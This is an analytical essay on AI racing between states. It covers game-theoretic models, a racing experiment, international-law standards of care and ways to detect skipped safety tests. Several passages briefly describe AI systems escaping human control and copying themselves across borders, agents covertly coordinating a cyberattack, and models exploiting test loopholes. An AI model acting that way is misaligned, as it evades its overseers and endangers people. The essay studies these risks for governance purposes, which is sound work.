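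Gan gives three reasons for the companies' speed. They discount the future, so they would rather have the benefits sooner. Each bears only part of the risk its speed creates, which Gan calls the "hazard externality". And each wants to win the prize, which Gan calls the contest. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. The contest's share is smaller if the hazard externality is removed first, and it averages 65% across the two orders. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 44% on average.

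The worked example shows why the order matters. If cutting corners no longer helped A to win, A would lose 18 by doing it. If the contest stayed but A counted B's losses from a catastrophe as its own, A would lose 16 by cutting corners. Either change would be enough to make A run its tests, so the defender and the critic are both right.

Gan's percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The share attributed to the contest is therefore whatever the other two causes don't explain. The model also fails to reproduce the assumed speed when the risk at full speed is below about 12%, so the percentages should not be applied to State A, where the risk is 8%.

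Gan's result partly supports A on restraint by a single racer. When one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. The resulting drop in risk is still a benefit, though much smaller than it would be under a common rule.

### Whether the other side really would have done it

In the worked example, each state does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. In other races, the best choice depends on what the rival will do, so whether competition excuses the risk depends on that fact too.

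*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a slower, steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises the further it goes. Each company can see what the other is doing and respond.

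If the danger beyond the line is low, both companies race. If it is high, both racing is not an equilibrium, because a company would gain by pausing at the line for a while even if its rival never slowed. In between, there are two equilibria, one in which both companies race and one in which both "pace", meaning they move no faster than safety knowledge allows.

One of the paper's numerical examples lies in this middle range. Two companies that start level get a payoff of 0.40 each if both pace forever and about 0.345 each if both race. A company that slows down when it has a slight lead, while its rival keeps racing, gets about 0.340. So each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

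In such a race, the prize and the danger don't determine whether "the other side would have done it" is true. The claim can also become true because both governments believe it. Government A therefore needs evidence of what government B would have done, such as whether A offered to run the tests at the same time and whether B refused. If A assumed the worst, it does not know whether its excuse is true.

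Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, it can secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival notices. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay in detection gives the cheat a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, because racing is a bad bet even for a company that can do it unnoticed.

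An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), looks at companies deciding when to stop for good. When the risk is high, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If they cannot monitor each other well, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a leader that learns a rival is close simply cuts safety to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can react to what they see, which gives each a reason not to cheat. States can react too, so this model is probably the better guide to the effects of secrecy. It describes companies that care only about profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.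 They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players also cared about harm to society.

### What people do in a race

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a £2 prize.

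A player who won the race could still lose all their earnings from it. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% in each of the other two. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were not more careful than those facing 60%, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that they would be. A second prediction, that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, also failed.

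The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which is equivalent to a 50% chance rising to about 70%. In a fuller analysis, this ratio was about 1.9 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a similar analysis that left out the player's first-round choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent took slightly more risk when they were ahead. Position had no clear effect when these situations were analyzed together.

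The experiment is limited evidence about A's excuse. It cannot show how readily people endanger others, because participants risked only their own money. It also cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. It does make "they did it first" believable as a description of how people react. But participants could still choose Safe under that pressure, and they did so about 42% of the time, even though Unsafe always paid more in the current round.

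### The case that a worse rival might win

The strongest defence of racing is that the world would be much worse off if the rival won. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to improve safety, such as by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment. The United States could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength, he argued.

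This is a serious argument. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rivals know its position takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The argument also applies to safety alone, since a victory for A might be less dangerous if B is far more reckless, even if A has cut some corners.

By cutting corners, A raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, lowers B's by the same amount, and raises the chance of catastrophe by six points. A neutral country should accept that trade only if the harm from B winning instead of A would be at least 30% as great as the harm from the catastrophe. Permanent totalitarian rule over the whole world might be that harmful, but a loss of market share or prestige would not. If A's decision makes a previously careful B cut corners too, each again wins half the time, so neither gains an advantage and the risk has risen from 2% to 14%.

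To test the argument about safety, suppose instead that only the winner's system is dangerous and that B is already cutting corners. If A runs its tests, it has a 30% chance of winning, and its system would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe. If A skips them, it has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk from its system rises to 8%. Skipping the tests then lowers the total risk only if B's system has more than a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, over twice the risk from A's untested system. The argument can therefore succeed, but A would need good evidence that B's system is that dangerous.

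Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner takes too much for granted. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States. China might start a preventive war before the United States built superintelligence. Even if China did not, the United States would still have to intimidate it into accepting an American safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, because it will not matter much which country built a system that escapes human control. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

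They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in support, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. If the US government acts on that story, it may push China into a race that China has not yet joined.

The reply about the Trump administration might no longer apply if the government or its policy changed. The danger of extinction does not settle the matter either, because if B really were racing with a much more dangerous system, A's restraint might leave the world at greater risk. The doubt about whether China is racing matters so much because the argument about safety depends on there being a reckless rival.

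Even if Aschenbrenner is right, his argument does little to excuse State A. He wants a country to build a lead so that it has time to be careful. State A has no lead, and it saved time by skipping the work that a lead is supposed to allow time for. It might answer that it is cutting corners now to gain a lead that it will use to be careful later, but the 8% risk comes from the system it is building now.

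B can say all of this about A too. One of them may be right, since some governments are worse than others. But if each acts on its own opinion of the other, both cut corners. Countries outside the race therefore have good reason to ask for evidence that comes from neither racer.

### What fear of B can excuse

A's fear of B is a convincing explanation for the risks A takes. The models show how sensible governments can end up taking risks that leave all of them worse off, and the experiment suggests that people readily match a rival's risk-taking. This explanation helps other states work out what would change A's behaviour, but it does not make A any less to blame.

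Whether the fear is a *mitigating factor* depends on what A knew and what it tried. Other states should blame A less if it had good evidence that B was skipping its own tests, if it had offered to test in parallel and B had refused, or if it had run the tests it had time for. They should blame A more if it was well ahead or had never asked B. As described, A has only its fear, which should reduce the blame only slightly.

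A *justification* has to satisfy the people whose lives State A put at risk, including those in countries that could never win the race. A would have to show that a victory for B, or B's system itself, would be much worse; that skipping the tests made that outcome less likely, after allowing for B's response; and that no safer course would have worked. A has shown none of this, so its conduct was reckless.

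Different facts could change the verdict. Suppose A had learned that B was cutting corners on a system that B's own scientists gave a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that only the winner's system was dangerous. A would then have lowered the total risk from about 29% to 24% by skipping its tests. Even so, A would need to explain why it had not first taken the evidence to B's government, which would not want the catastrophe either.

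## Setting the standard of care for a state

State A's conduct was reckless, but that alone does not make it unlawful. International law has no general offence of recklessness for states, and no treaty in force requires a government to run particular safety tests on advanced AI. A country that wants to hold A to account must identify an obligation A already has, then establish the standard of care, meaning how much effort A had to make to avoid the harm.

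### Fault depends on the rule

The Articles on State Responsibility set out the general rules on when a state is responsible. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of expert lawyers, adopted them in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts use them widely. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), which reprints them with the Commission's commentary, records 154 instances in which international courts and other bodies had referred to them by January 2010.

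Article 2 requires that the conduct count as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution, and that it breach one of the state's international obligations. Neither requirement includes a state of mind. The Commission left that to the "primary" rules, which contain the obligations themselves. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. If a primary rule has no mental element, only the state's conduct matters. A state that has promised to pass a certain law breaks its promise by not passing it, whether it refused or forgot.

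The drafter of an AI treaty therefore has to choose a standard. Under a rule against *intended* harm, only misuse is a breach, so State A would comply, as would a state that had never tested anything. Under *due diligence*, or the closely related standard of objective reasonableness, a state must do what a reasonable state would do in its position, so recklessness and negligence are both breaches. Under *strict liability*, a state is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

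### Whether force has to be intentional

Lawyers already disagree about the standard for one of the most important rules between states, the ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The text doesn't mention intention. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, finds that most specialists think force must be intentional, but that they can mean different things by "intentional".

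Suppose state A fires a missile at a radar station in state B. If the missile hits a hospital in B instead, A has broken the ban under every reading except the narrowest, which requires A to hit its chosen target. If the missile hits state C, A has broken the ban only under the broadest reading, where intending to use force against anybody is enough. If a technical fault launches the missile, A has not broken the ban under any of these readings.

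Buchan rejects all three and argues that a state breaks the ban if its conduct caused the damage and a reasonable state would have foreseen it. He cites China's response in 1999, when American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade because their map showed it in the wrong place. China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". He also relies on recent government statements about cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand take account of effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union uses a similar test.

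Buchan argues that if a state deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing, it should have foreseen almost anything the system goes on to do. This would be a demanding rule, because the state could not then plead surprise. Buchan would apply the same reasoning to a system that developed an ability to attack that nobody had given it.

The evidence for Buchan's view is not conclusive. He admits that none of the governments he quotes on the Belgrade bombing cited the ban on force. There is also evidence against his view. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that it had mistaken for a fighter jet. The United States suggested that a mistake of fact might excuse it, and several other governments, including Britain and France, seemed to agree. Iran argued that even a mistake would have been grossly negligent and reckless, and still unlawful. The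 two countries settled in 1996, so the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, never ruled on the question. An AI treaty should state its standard, because the existing law may not supply one.

### What a reasonable state would do

The main alternative to Buchan's rule excuses a mistake if the state made it honestly and reasonably. Lawyers have applied this standard to three hypothetical failures involving armed underwater drones.

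In the simplest case, state A's drones malfunction and sink two of state B's warships, mistaking them for attackers while they pass lawfully through A's waters. Under strict liability, A is in breach however careful it was, while under a reasonableness standard, the outcome depends on how carefully A built and tested the drones. A should have to prove that it was careful, since it has the records. A reasonable state would also switch the drones off after such an error and test them again.

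The second failure is sabotage. B corrupts the data A uses to train its drones, and the drones fire on a cruise ship from country C. If B did this before A's final tests, A is probably in breach, because good security should have kept B out and good tests should have exposed the damage. A has a better defence if B struck later and A's security was reasonable. B may also be responsible to C if it could have foreseen that the drones would fire on somebody.

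In the third case, A's drones use sonar to inspect some of B's. B's drones jam the signal, A's fire warning shots, and B's sink A's. Neither government wanted a fight, and each had tested its own drones, but not against another country's. Ten years ago this might have been an unforeseeable accident, but states now increasingly use such drones, so both governments should have expected the encounter. This case is especially relevant to racing states, because secrecy makes it hard for either to test against the other's systems.

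A reasonable state would train its system on enough good data, test it during development and again in realistic conditions, and have lawyers review the weapon. Because the technology is new and a mistake could start a war, there is a case for also requiring very high confidence in the system's performance, attacks by friendly hackers, and trials against an opposing AI. If governments do not accept that reasonable care already includes these checks, a treaty could require them under a higher standard, an "abundance of caution". State A would fail either standard, and since it had planned the tests itself, it can hardly argue that no reasonable state would have run them.

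Buchan's approach and the reasonableness standard will often give the same answer, since good testing makes an accident less foreseeable and the state's conduct more reasonable. They can differ when a careful state knows that some risk remains. Suppose A had run every test and taken every precaution, and still suffered a catastrophe. It may have acted reasonably, unless it was unreasonable to build the system at all. But its scientists had told it about the 2% risk, and Buchan does not accept reasonable precautions as a defence if the harm was foreseeable. For example, he would hold a state responsible if it planted a virus in a sealed nuclear facility and a technician accidentally let it out, however hard the state had tried to contain it.

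Buchan also asks whether a reasonable state would expect the harm "in the ordinary course of events". A 2% chance may not meet that test, and perhaps neither would an 8% chance. A treaty based on foreseeability would have to specify how likely the harm must be.

The ban on force is a poor fit for State A's conduct. It applies to weapons and the damage they do, whereas A is developing a system that it has not used against anyone. A also would not breach the ban until damage occurred, so it could lawfully keep taking the risk until then.

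### The duty to prevent harm abroad

States also have a duty to prevent significant harm to other countries from activities on their territory. This duty is part of customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as legally binding. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) applies a version of the duty to activities that are lawful in themselves. It includes activities with a small chance of causing disaster, which fairly describes A's project.

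The standard is due diligence. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk, and it must take more care when the danger is greater. The International Law Commission preferred prevention to compensation because money often cannot restore what people have lost, which is even more true after an AI catastrophe than after the pollution of a river.

Under this duty, countries at risk are entitled to a say in how the state manages the danger, but they cannot veto the project. A failure to take precautions also does not make the project itself unlawful. B could therefore use the duty to demand that A run its tests, but not that A stop building.

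There is also some doubt about whether the articles cover AI. They apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which plainly include smoke, floods and radiation. An AI system that copies itself onto foreign computers crosses the border as data. If it then cut off a hospital's electricity and patients died, the harm would be physical, but A could argue that nothing physical had left its territory. A treaty could close this gap by explicitly covering harm caused through computer networks.

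The International Court of Justice explained what due diligence involves in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, in which Argentina sued Uruguay over two pulp mills on the river between them. The court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It must pass good rules, enforce them, and monitor both public and private operators. If an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, the state must assess its environmental impact before the project goes ahead. The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by not properly informing Argentina and negotiating with it before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved that the working mill was causing unlawful harm.

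A later case helps A's critics even more. In 2015 the court held that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the impact of a road it was building beside the San Juan River, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. A state normally breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens, but it can breach a duty to assess the danger before any harm occurs. On this reasoning, other countries could object as soon as A cancelled its tests.

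State A might reply that it did assess the danger, since its scientists produced the figures of 2% and 8%. That is reasonable, and the court also left the content of an assessment largely to each state's own law. But the duty of diligence requires more than an estimate, and a state that learns how to cut a risk by three quarters and chooses not to has not used all the means at its disposal. Whether judges would extend rulings about rivers to AI is a harder question. They would not need to if a treaty named the required tests.

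The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion from July 2025, applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gas emissions. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's note *A landmark climate verdict* explains that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. If the same were true of AI, a country with no part in the race could complain about A without showing that A had harmed it in particular. According to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, the duty also includes regulating private companies.

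Advisory opinions don't bind states. Climate law also has advantages that AI law lacks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that the court emphasised the role of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, so they can hardly deny knowing what is in them. The survey by Bengio and colleagues is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it lacks the same authority.

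### The argument from precaution

A's government accepted that its system was dangerous, but other governments may say that the danger is too speculative to require any action. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the human right to life still obliges states to take regulatory action against the risk of human extinction from AI. The paper relies on the precautionary principle, which it regards as part of general international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. Experts disagree about the probability of extinction from AI, but generally agree that it is above zero.

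The first difficulty is the principle's disputed status. The International Court of Justice has never declared it a binding rule of customary law, and in 2011 the seabed chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal saw only a trend toward making it one.

The right to life also has a limited reach. Human rights treaties mainly protect people under a state's own jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets this more broadly, to include people abroad whose lives a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. But the United States has long denied that the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applies outside its territory, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. This is a serious gap if the race is between those two countries.

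State A could also use the precautionary principle to defend racing, by arguing that permanent rule by state B would be irreversible too and that precaution therefore requires A to win. The principle does not establish which danger deserves more weight. A duty to "regulate" is also vague, since a government could pass a strict testing law and then exempt its own laboratory.

Druzin and colleagues' argument adds little to the case against State A, which has a clear estimate of the risk and so already falls under the ordinary duty of prevention. The argument matters more for a government whose scientists cannot agree whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, because that government could not use the disagreement as a reason to do nothing.

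### Force majeure and necessity

If A's system escaped and harmed B, A might plead *force majeure*. This defense excuses a breach of international law when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible, such as a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace.

This plea would fail because A's scientists had foreseen the escape and given it a probability. Under Article 23(2) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state also can't rely on force majeure if its own conduct brought the situation about, or if it "has assumed the risk of that situation occurring". According to the commentary, a state can assume a risk by its conduct as well as by agreement. A's officials chose an 8% risk over a 2% risk, knowing both figures. They might object that they accepted the danger without accepting responsibility for it, but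 they would still have to show that the escape was unforeseen and that A's own conduct didn't bring it about.

An accident does not by itself excuse a state either. The United Nations volume describes a 1906 incident in which a French warship was holding rifle practice in the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. A bullet fatally wounded an officer on the USS *Chattanooga* as the ship entered. The US government agreed that the death was an accident but argued that the French officers should have stopped the firing while the ship passed. It obtained reparation.

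A's real excuse is its fear of B, which in law is a plea of *necessity*. Under Article 25, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

A would struggle to meet any of these conditions. It has to establish the peril objectively, but it only has a suspicion about B. Breaking the obligation has to be the only way to avoid the peril, and other lawful options count even if they are slower or more expensive. These include cooperating with other states, but A never proposed parallel testing. Skipping the tests endangered the lives of people in B and elsewhere, which are surely an essential interest. A state also can't plead necessity if it substantially contributed to the emergency,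 and A is one of the two countries in the race.

Britain's conduct in 1967 is a more convincing example. The oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* had run aground outside British waters and was spilling oil towards the coast of Cornwall. Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil only after other remedies had failed, and no state protested. A would be closer to Britain's position if it had first shown B's government proof of a far more dangerous system and been turned away. The commentary's example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German chancellor defended by saying that necessity knows no law.

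### Paying without fault

In the 1972 Space Liability Convention, states accepted strict liability for a dangerous technology. A state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, and the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. But if the object damages another country's satellite in space, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. People on the ground get stronger protection than countries that have chosen to operate in space. An AI treaty could make a similar distinction, with strict liability towards countries outside the race and fault-based liability between the racing countries.

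The convention's best-known test came in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union under both the convention and general principles of law. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada did not have to prove Soviet carelessness, but it recovered only about a fifth of its costs, after three years.

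In the worked example of the race, full liability would turn A's gain of 2 from cutting corners into a loss of 16, because A would have to cover B's loss of 18 from the extra risk. Liability would deter A if A expected to pay more than a ninth of B's losses, so even Canada's rate of recovery would be enough.

In theory, due diligence gives A a stronger incentive to run its tests than strict liability does. A would owe nothing if it ran them. If A skipped them and a catastrophe followed, a court would probably blame the skipped tests, since they would have prevented three in four such catastrophes. A would then owe the whole loss, and with an 8% risk its expected payment would be 24. But the court would first have to find out whether A had been careful. Strict liability avoids that inquiry, though B would still have to prove that A's system caused the harm. Strict liability also makes a careful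 A pay for its remaining 2% risk, which gives A a reason to consider whether to build the system at all.

Both rules depend on A being able to pay. After a catastrophe that killed millions, A might be bankrupt or no longer exist, and nobody could compensate anyone for human extinction. Strict liability is therefore most useful for smaller accidents. A treaty can combine it with a duty of care, much as the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on sharing the losses from hazardous activities preserve any claim against a state for failing to prevent the harm.

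### What a state knows

Due diligence depends on what a state knew or should have known, but a government's knowledge is spread among many people. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The court did not have to name an official who knew about the mines, because it was enough that Albania knew, or must have known, about them and did not warn other countries.

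The law of responsibility treats the state as a single legal person, even if its ministries are separate bodies under its own law. Suppose A's science ministry has the 8% estimate, and its defence ministry cancels the tests without reading it. A should not be able to escape responsibility by arguing that the defence ministry did not know the estimate. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a real example. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the CIA did not correct its map when it reviewed it in 1997 and 1998. American diplomats presumably knew where the embassy was, but that knowledge did not reach the people choosing the target.

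Adding up everything a government's employees know can exaggerate its guilt. One office may know that a test is essential while another knows that the laboratory has cancelled it, without anyone knowing both. The state has still failed in its duty, because a reasonable government would have put the two facts together. But it hasn't been reckless, since nobody consciously took the risk. Pooled knowledge should therefore be enough to establish a breach, while the seriousness of the breach should depend on what the decision-makers themselves had heard or had chosen not to hear. Due diligence thus covers failures like the one at Three Mile Island, which fall outside the definition of reckless racing.

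A state is not automatically presumed to know what a private company knows, and whether the company's conduct counts as the state's own is a separate question. But *Pulp Mills* established that due diligence includes monitoring private operators. If A allows a company to train a dangerous system and never asks for the test results, other states should judge A by what it would have learned from asking. If the company gave false results to a competent inspector, A may have done all that due diligence requires.

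### The three standards applied to State A

In each row of the table, A's system causes a catastrophe in B.

| State A | Rule against intended harm | Due diligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran every test | No breach | No breach, unless a reasonable state would not have built the system | Pays |
| Had no safer method | No breach | Same question: would a reasonable state have built it? | Pays |
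| Did not know the risk but should have | No breach | Breach | Pays |
| Knew the risk and skipped the tests | No breach | Breach | Pays |
| Used the system to attack B | Breach | Breach | Pays |

A rule that banned only intended harm would leave reckless racing lawful, so a state under pressure to race could comply without changing its behavior. Strict liability would compensate the injured state whenever the state that caused the harm could pay, but it would not distinguish a state that ran every test from one that ran none.

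Due diligence is the best basis for deciding whether A has broken a rule. But it requires reasonable care, and "reasonable" means little when no state has an established practice. Two racing governments could each point to the other's low standards as normal. The treaty should therefore list the tests that every party must run and make skipping any of them a breach, even if no harm follows. The separate limit on total risk is still necessary, because a standard of reasonable care does not settle whether a state that has run every test may go ahead.

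## Gathering evidence that a state is cutting corners

A treaty that requires specific tests achieves little unless other states can find out whether a party ran them. The example of State A has so far assumed that everyone knows about its skipped tests and its two risk figures. Real inspectors would have to uncover these facts, and where they should look depends on what they suspect.

### Evidence of misuse, accident and reckless racing

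An inspector who suspects misuse needs proof of a forbidden act or purpose, and should assume that the state is hiding it. Proof is easiest to get when the forbidden object has a physical signature. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built equipment that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No such detector exists for AI, and although researchers can partly examine a model's inner workings, they can't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. A model that finds weaknesses in a power grid may look the same whether its owner wants to attack the grid or protect it.

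An inspector worried about accidents needs to see test results, incident reports and how staff really work. Usually only the developer has this information, so the inspector depends on the developer to share it honestly. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* notes that leading AI companies have no standard protocol for reporting serious incidents. Even a publicised incident can take weeks to understand. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was still reporting new details in mid-August, including that the agents had been communicating with one another.

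Proving reckless racing requires both kinds of evidence. To apply the four-part test to State A, an inspector needs the laboratory's test plan, the order that cancelled the tests, and proof that the figures of 2% and 8% reached the officials who gave the order. A might be open about its engineering but still hide the meeting. An inspector would see only the tests that A ran if they relied on what A disclosed, and would find nothing if they searched for a secret weapon.

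*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for AI companies. A level 1 audit takes a few weeks, and the auditors accept most of what the company says. The higher levels match the three suspicions fairly well.

| Suspicion | Evidence needed | What the state is likely to hide | Lowest audit level likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Test results, incident reports, actual working practice | Embarrassing failures, if it fears punishment | Level 2: months of work with internal records and staff interviews; detects negligence and cherry-picked results |
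| Reckless racing | All of that, plus what officials knew and which precautions they dropped | The decision | Level 3: years of access, with authority to examine any decision; detects most corner-cutting |
| Misuse | A forbidden act, order or purpose | Everything | Level 4: continuous checks that assume active deception |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They estimate that even the top levels would cost only several million dollars a year, so money is not the main obstacle. However, they warn that a level 3 audit would not satisfy anyone who believes the developer will cheat whenever it can. B probably believes this about A, so rivals may need level 4 even to check for corner-cutting.

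### Six indicators

The easiest indicator to see from abroad is a launch that moves forward after a rival's release. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, from The Decoder, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report in which sources said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is evidence of motive, but it does not show that OpenAI dropped any precaution. A developer can defeat the indicator by publishing no schedule, or by announcing a late date and then finishing "early", and a secret government project has no launch date to watch. Dates also move for other reasons. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked for a staggered launch because of security concerns.

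The time between the end of training and first use is better evidence of how much testing was done. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI's testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but only days for new models two years later. A short gap doesn't necessarily mean that testing was cut, because it may have begun during training. OpenAI has since promised to let outside groups assess its models at that stage, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. A developer can also leave a finished model idle and call the delay testing, so a long gap doesn't prove that any testing took place.

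Release dates may also mislead outsiders, since a laboratory can use a model internally long before releasing it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, with an auditor, and then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period. The period would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. Inspectors would then have a reliable start date, but they would still have to check that the developer ran tests during that time.

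The share of computing power that a laboratory devotes to safety work shows how seriously it takes safety, but the label is easy to abuse because some work fits under more than one heading. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A fall from 10% to 3% within one laboratory, under the same definition, would therefore be better evidence than a difference between two laboratories. Outsiders cannot see how a laboratory divides its computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that measurements such as power use may distinguish training a model from running one, but that they are too coarse to settle what kind of training it is. Inspectors would need the laboratory's own records of how it allocated its chips.

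A planned test that a state dropped is the best evidence about its precautions, because the plan shows that the state knew about the test and probably could have run it. But the plan has to be specific enough to show that a test was missed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer that promised to test often enough to keep a "safety buffer" without defining the buffer. Nobody could prove that this developer had missed a test. Governments can also keep their plans secret. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but is not publishing it.

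A state can also cut corners by weakening its tests without dropping any. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready when they should be looking for failures, and that competition leaves less time for adversarial testing. Models can add to the problem by exploiting loopholes in the tests, which Bengio and colleagues found has become more common.

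*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes that developers register their plans in advance for research that a treaty restricts. If a forbidden project is later discovered, either the reviewers misjudged the plan or the developer evaded the process, and evasion is hard to pass off as an accident. Advance registration should also work for safety tests. If A had filed its test plan before training began, inspectors could compare the plan with the results and rerun a sample of the tests.

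Overruled warnings are the best evidence that people knew of a risk, but inspectors can usually find them only inside the organisation, and not always in the developer's own files. Barkett and colleagues note that in the Boeing 737 MAX case, managers at the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had overruled their own engineers. Careful laboratories overrule warnings too, because specialists disagree, and a laboratory that welcomes dissent will have more warnings on file, so the replies are more revealing than the warnings. Barkett and colleagues want managers to answer safety objections in writing, and the objections to go to somebody outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. A reply suggests care if it cites a test result and carelessness if it cites B's launch date. A government can fake a clean file by telling its staff to raise concerns only in conversation.

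Some warnings are public. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the industry had not solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". When a country's leading developer has published such a warning, the government can hardly claim that it was not warned.

Staff testimony can cover everything, including things that leave no other trace. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that two outside researchers thought laboratories had often failed to deploy internal safeguards, a failure no satellite could detect. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Large projects also have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's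 GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

Testimony from employees can be unreliable because they can be mistaken, hold a grudge or work for the rival. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest paying rewards only for allegations that somebody else can confirm. A government can also restrict the decision to cut corners to a few loyal people, or coach those whom inspectors will interview. As AI does more of the research, there will be fewer people to ask.

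### What other states can check

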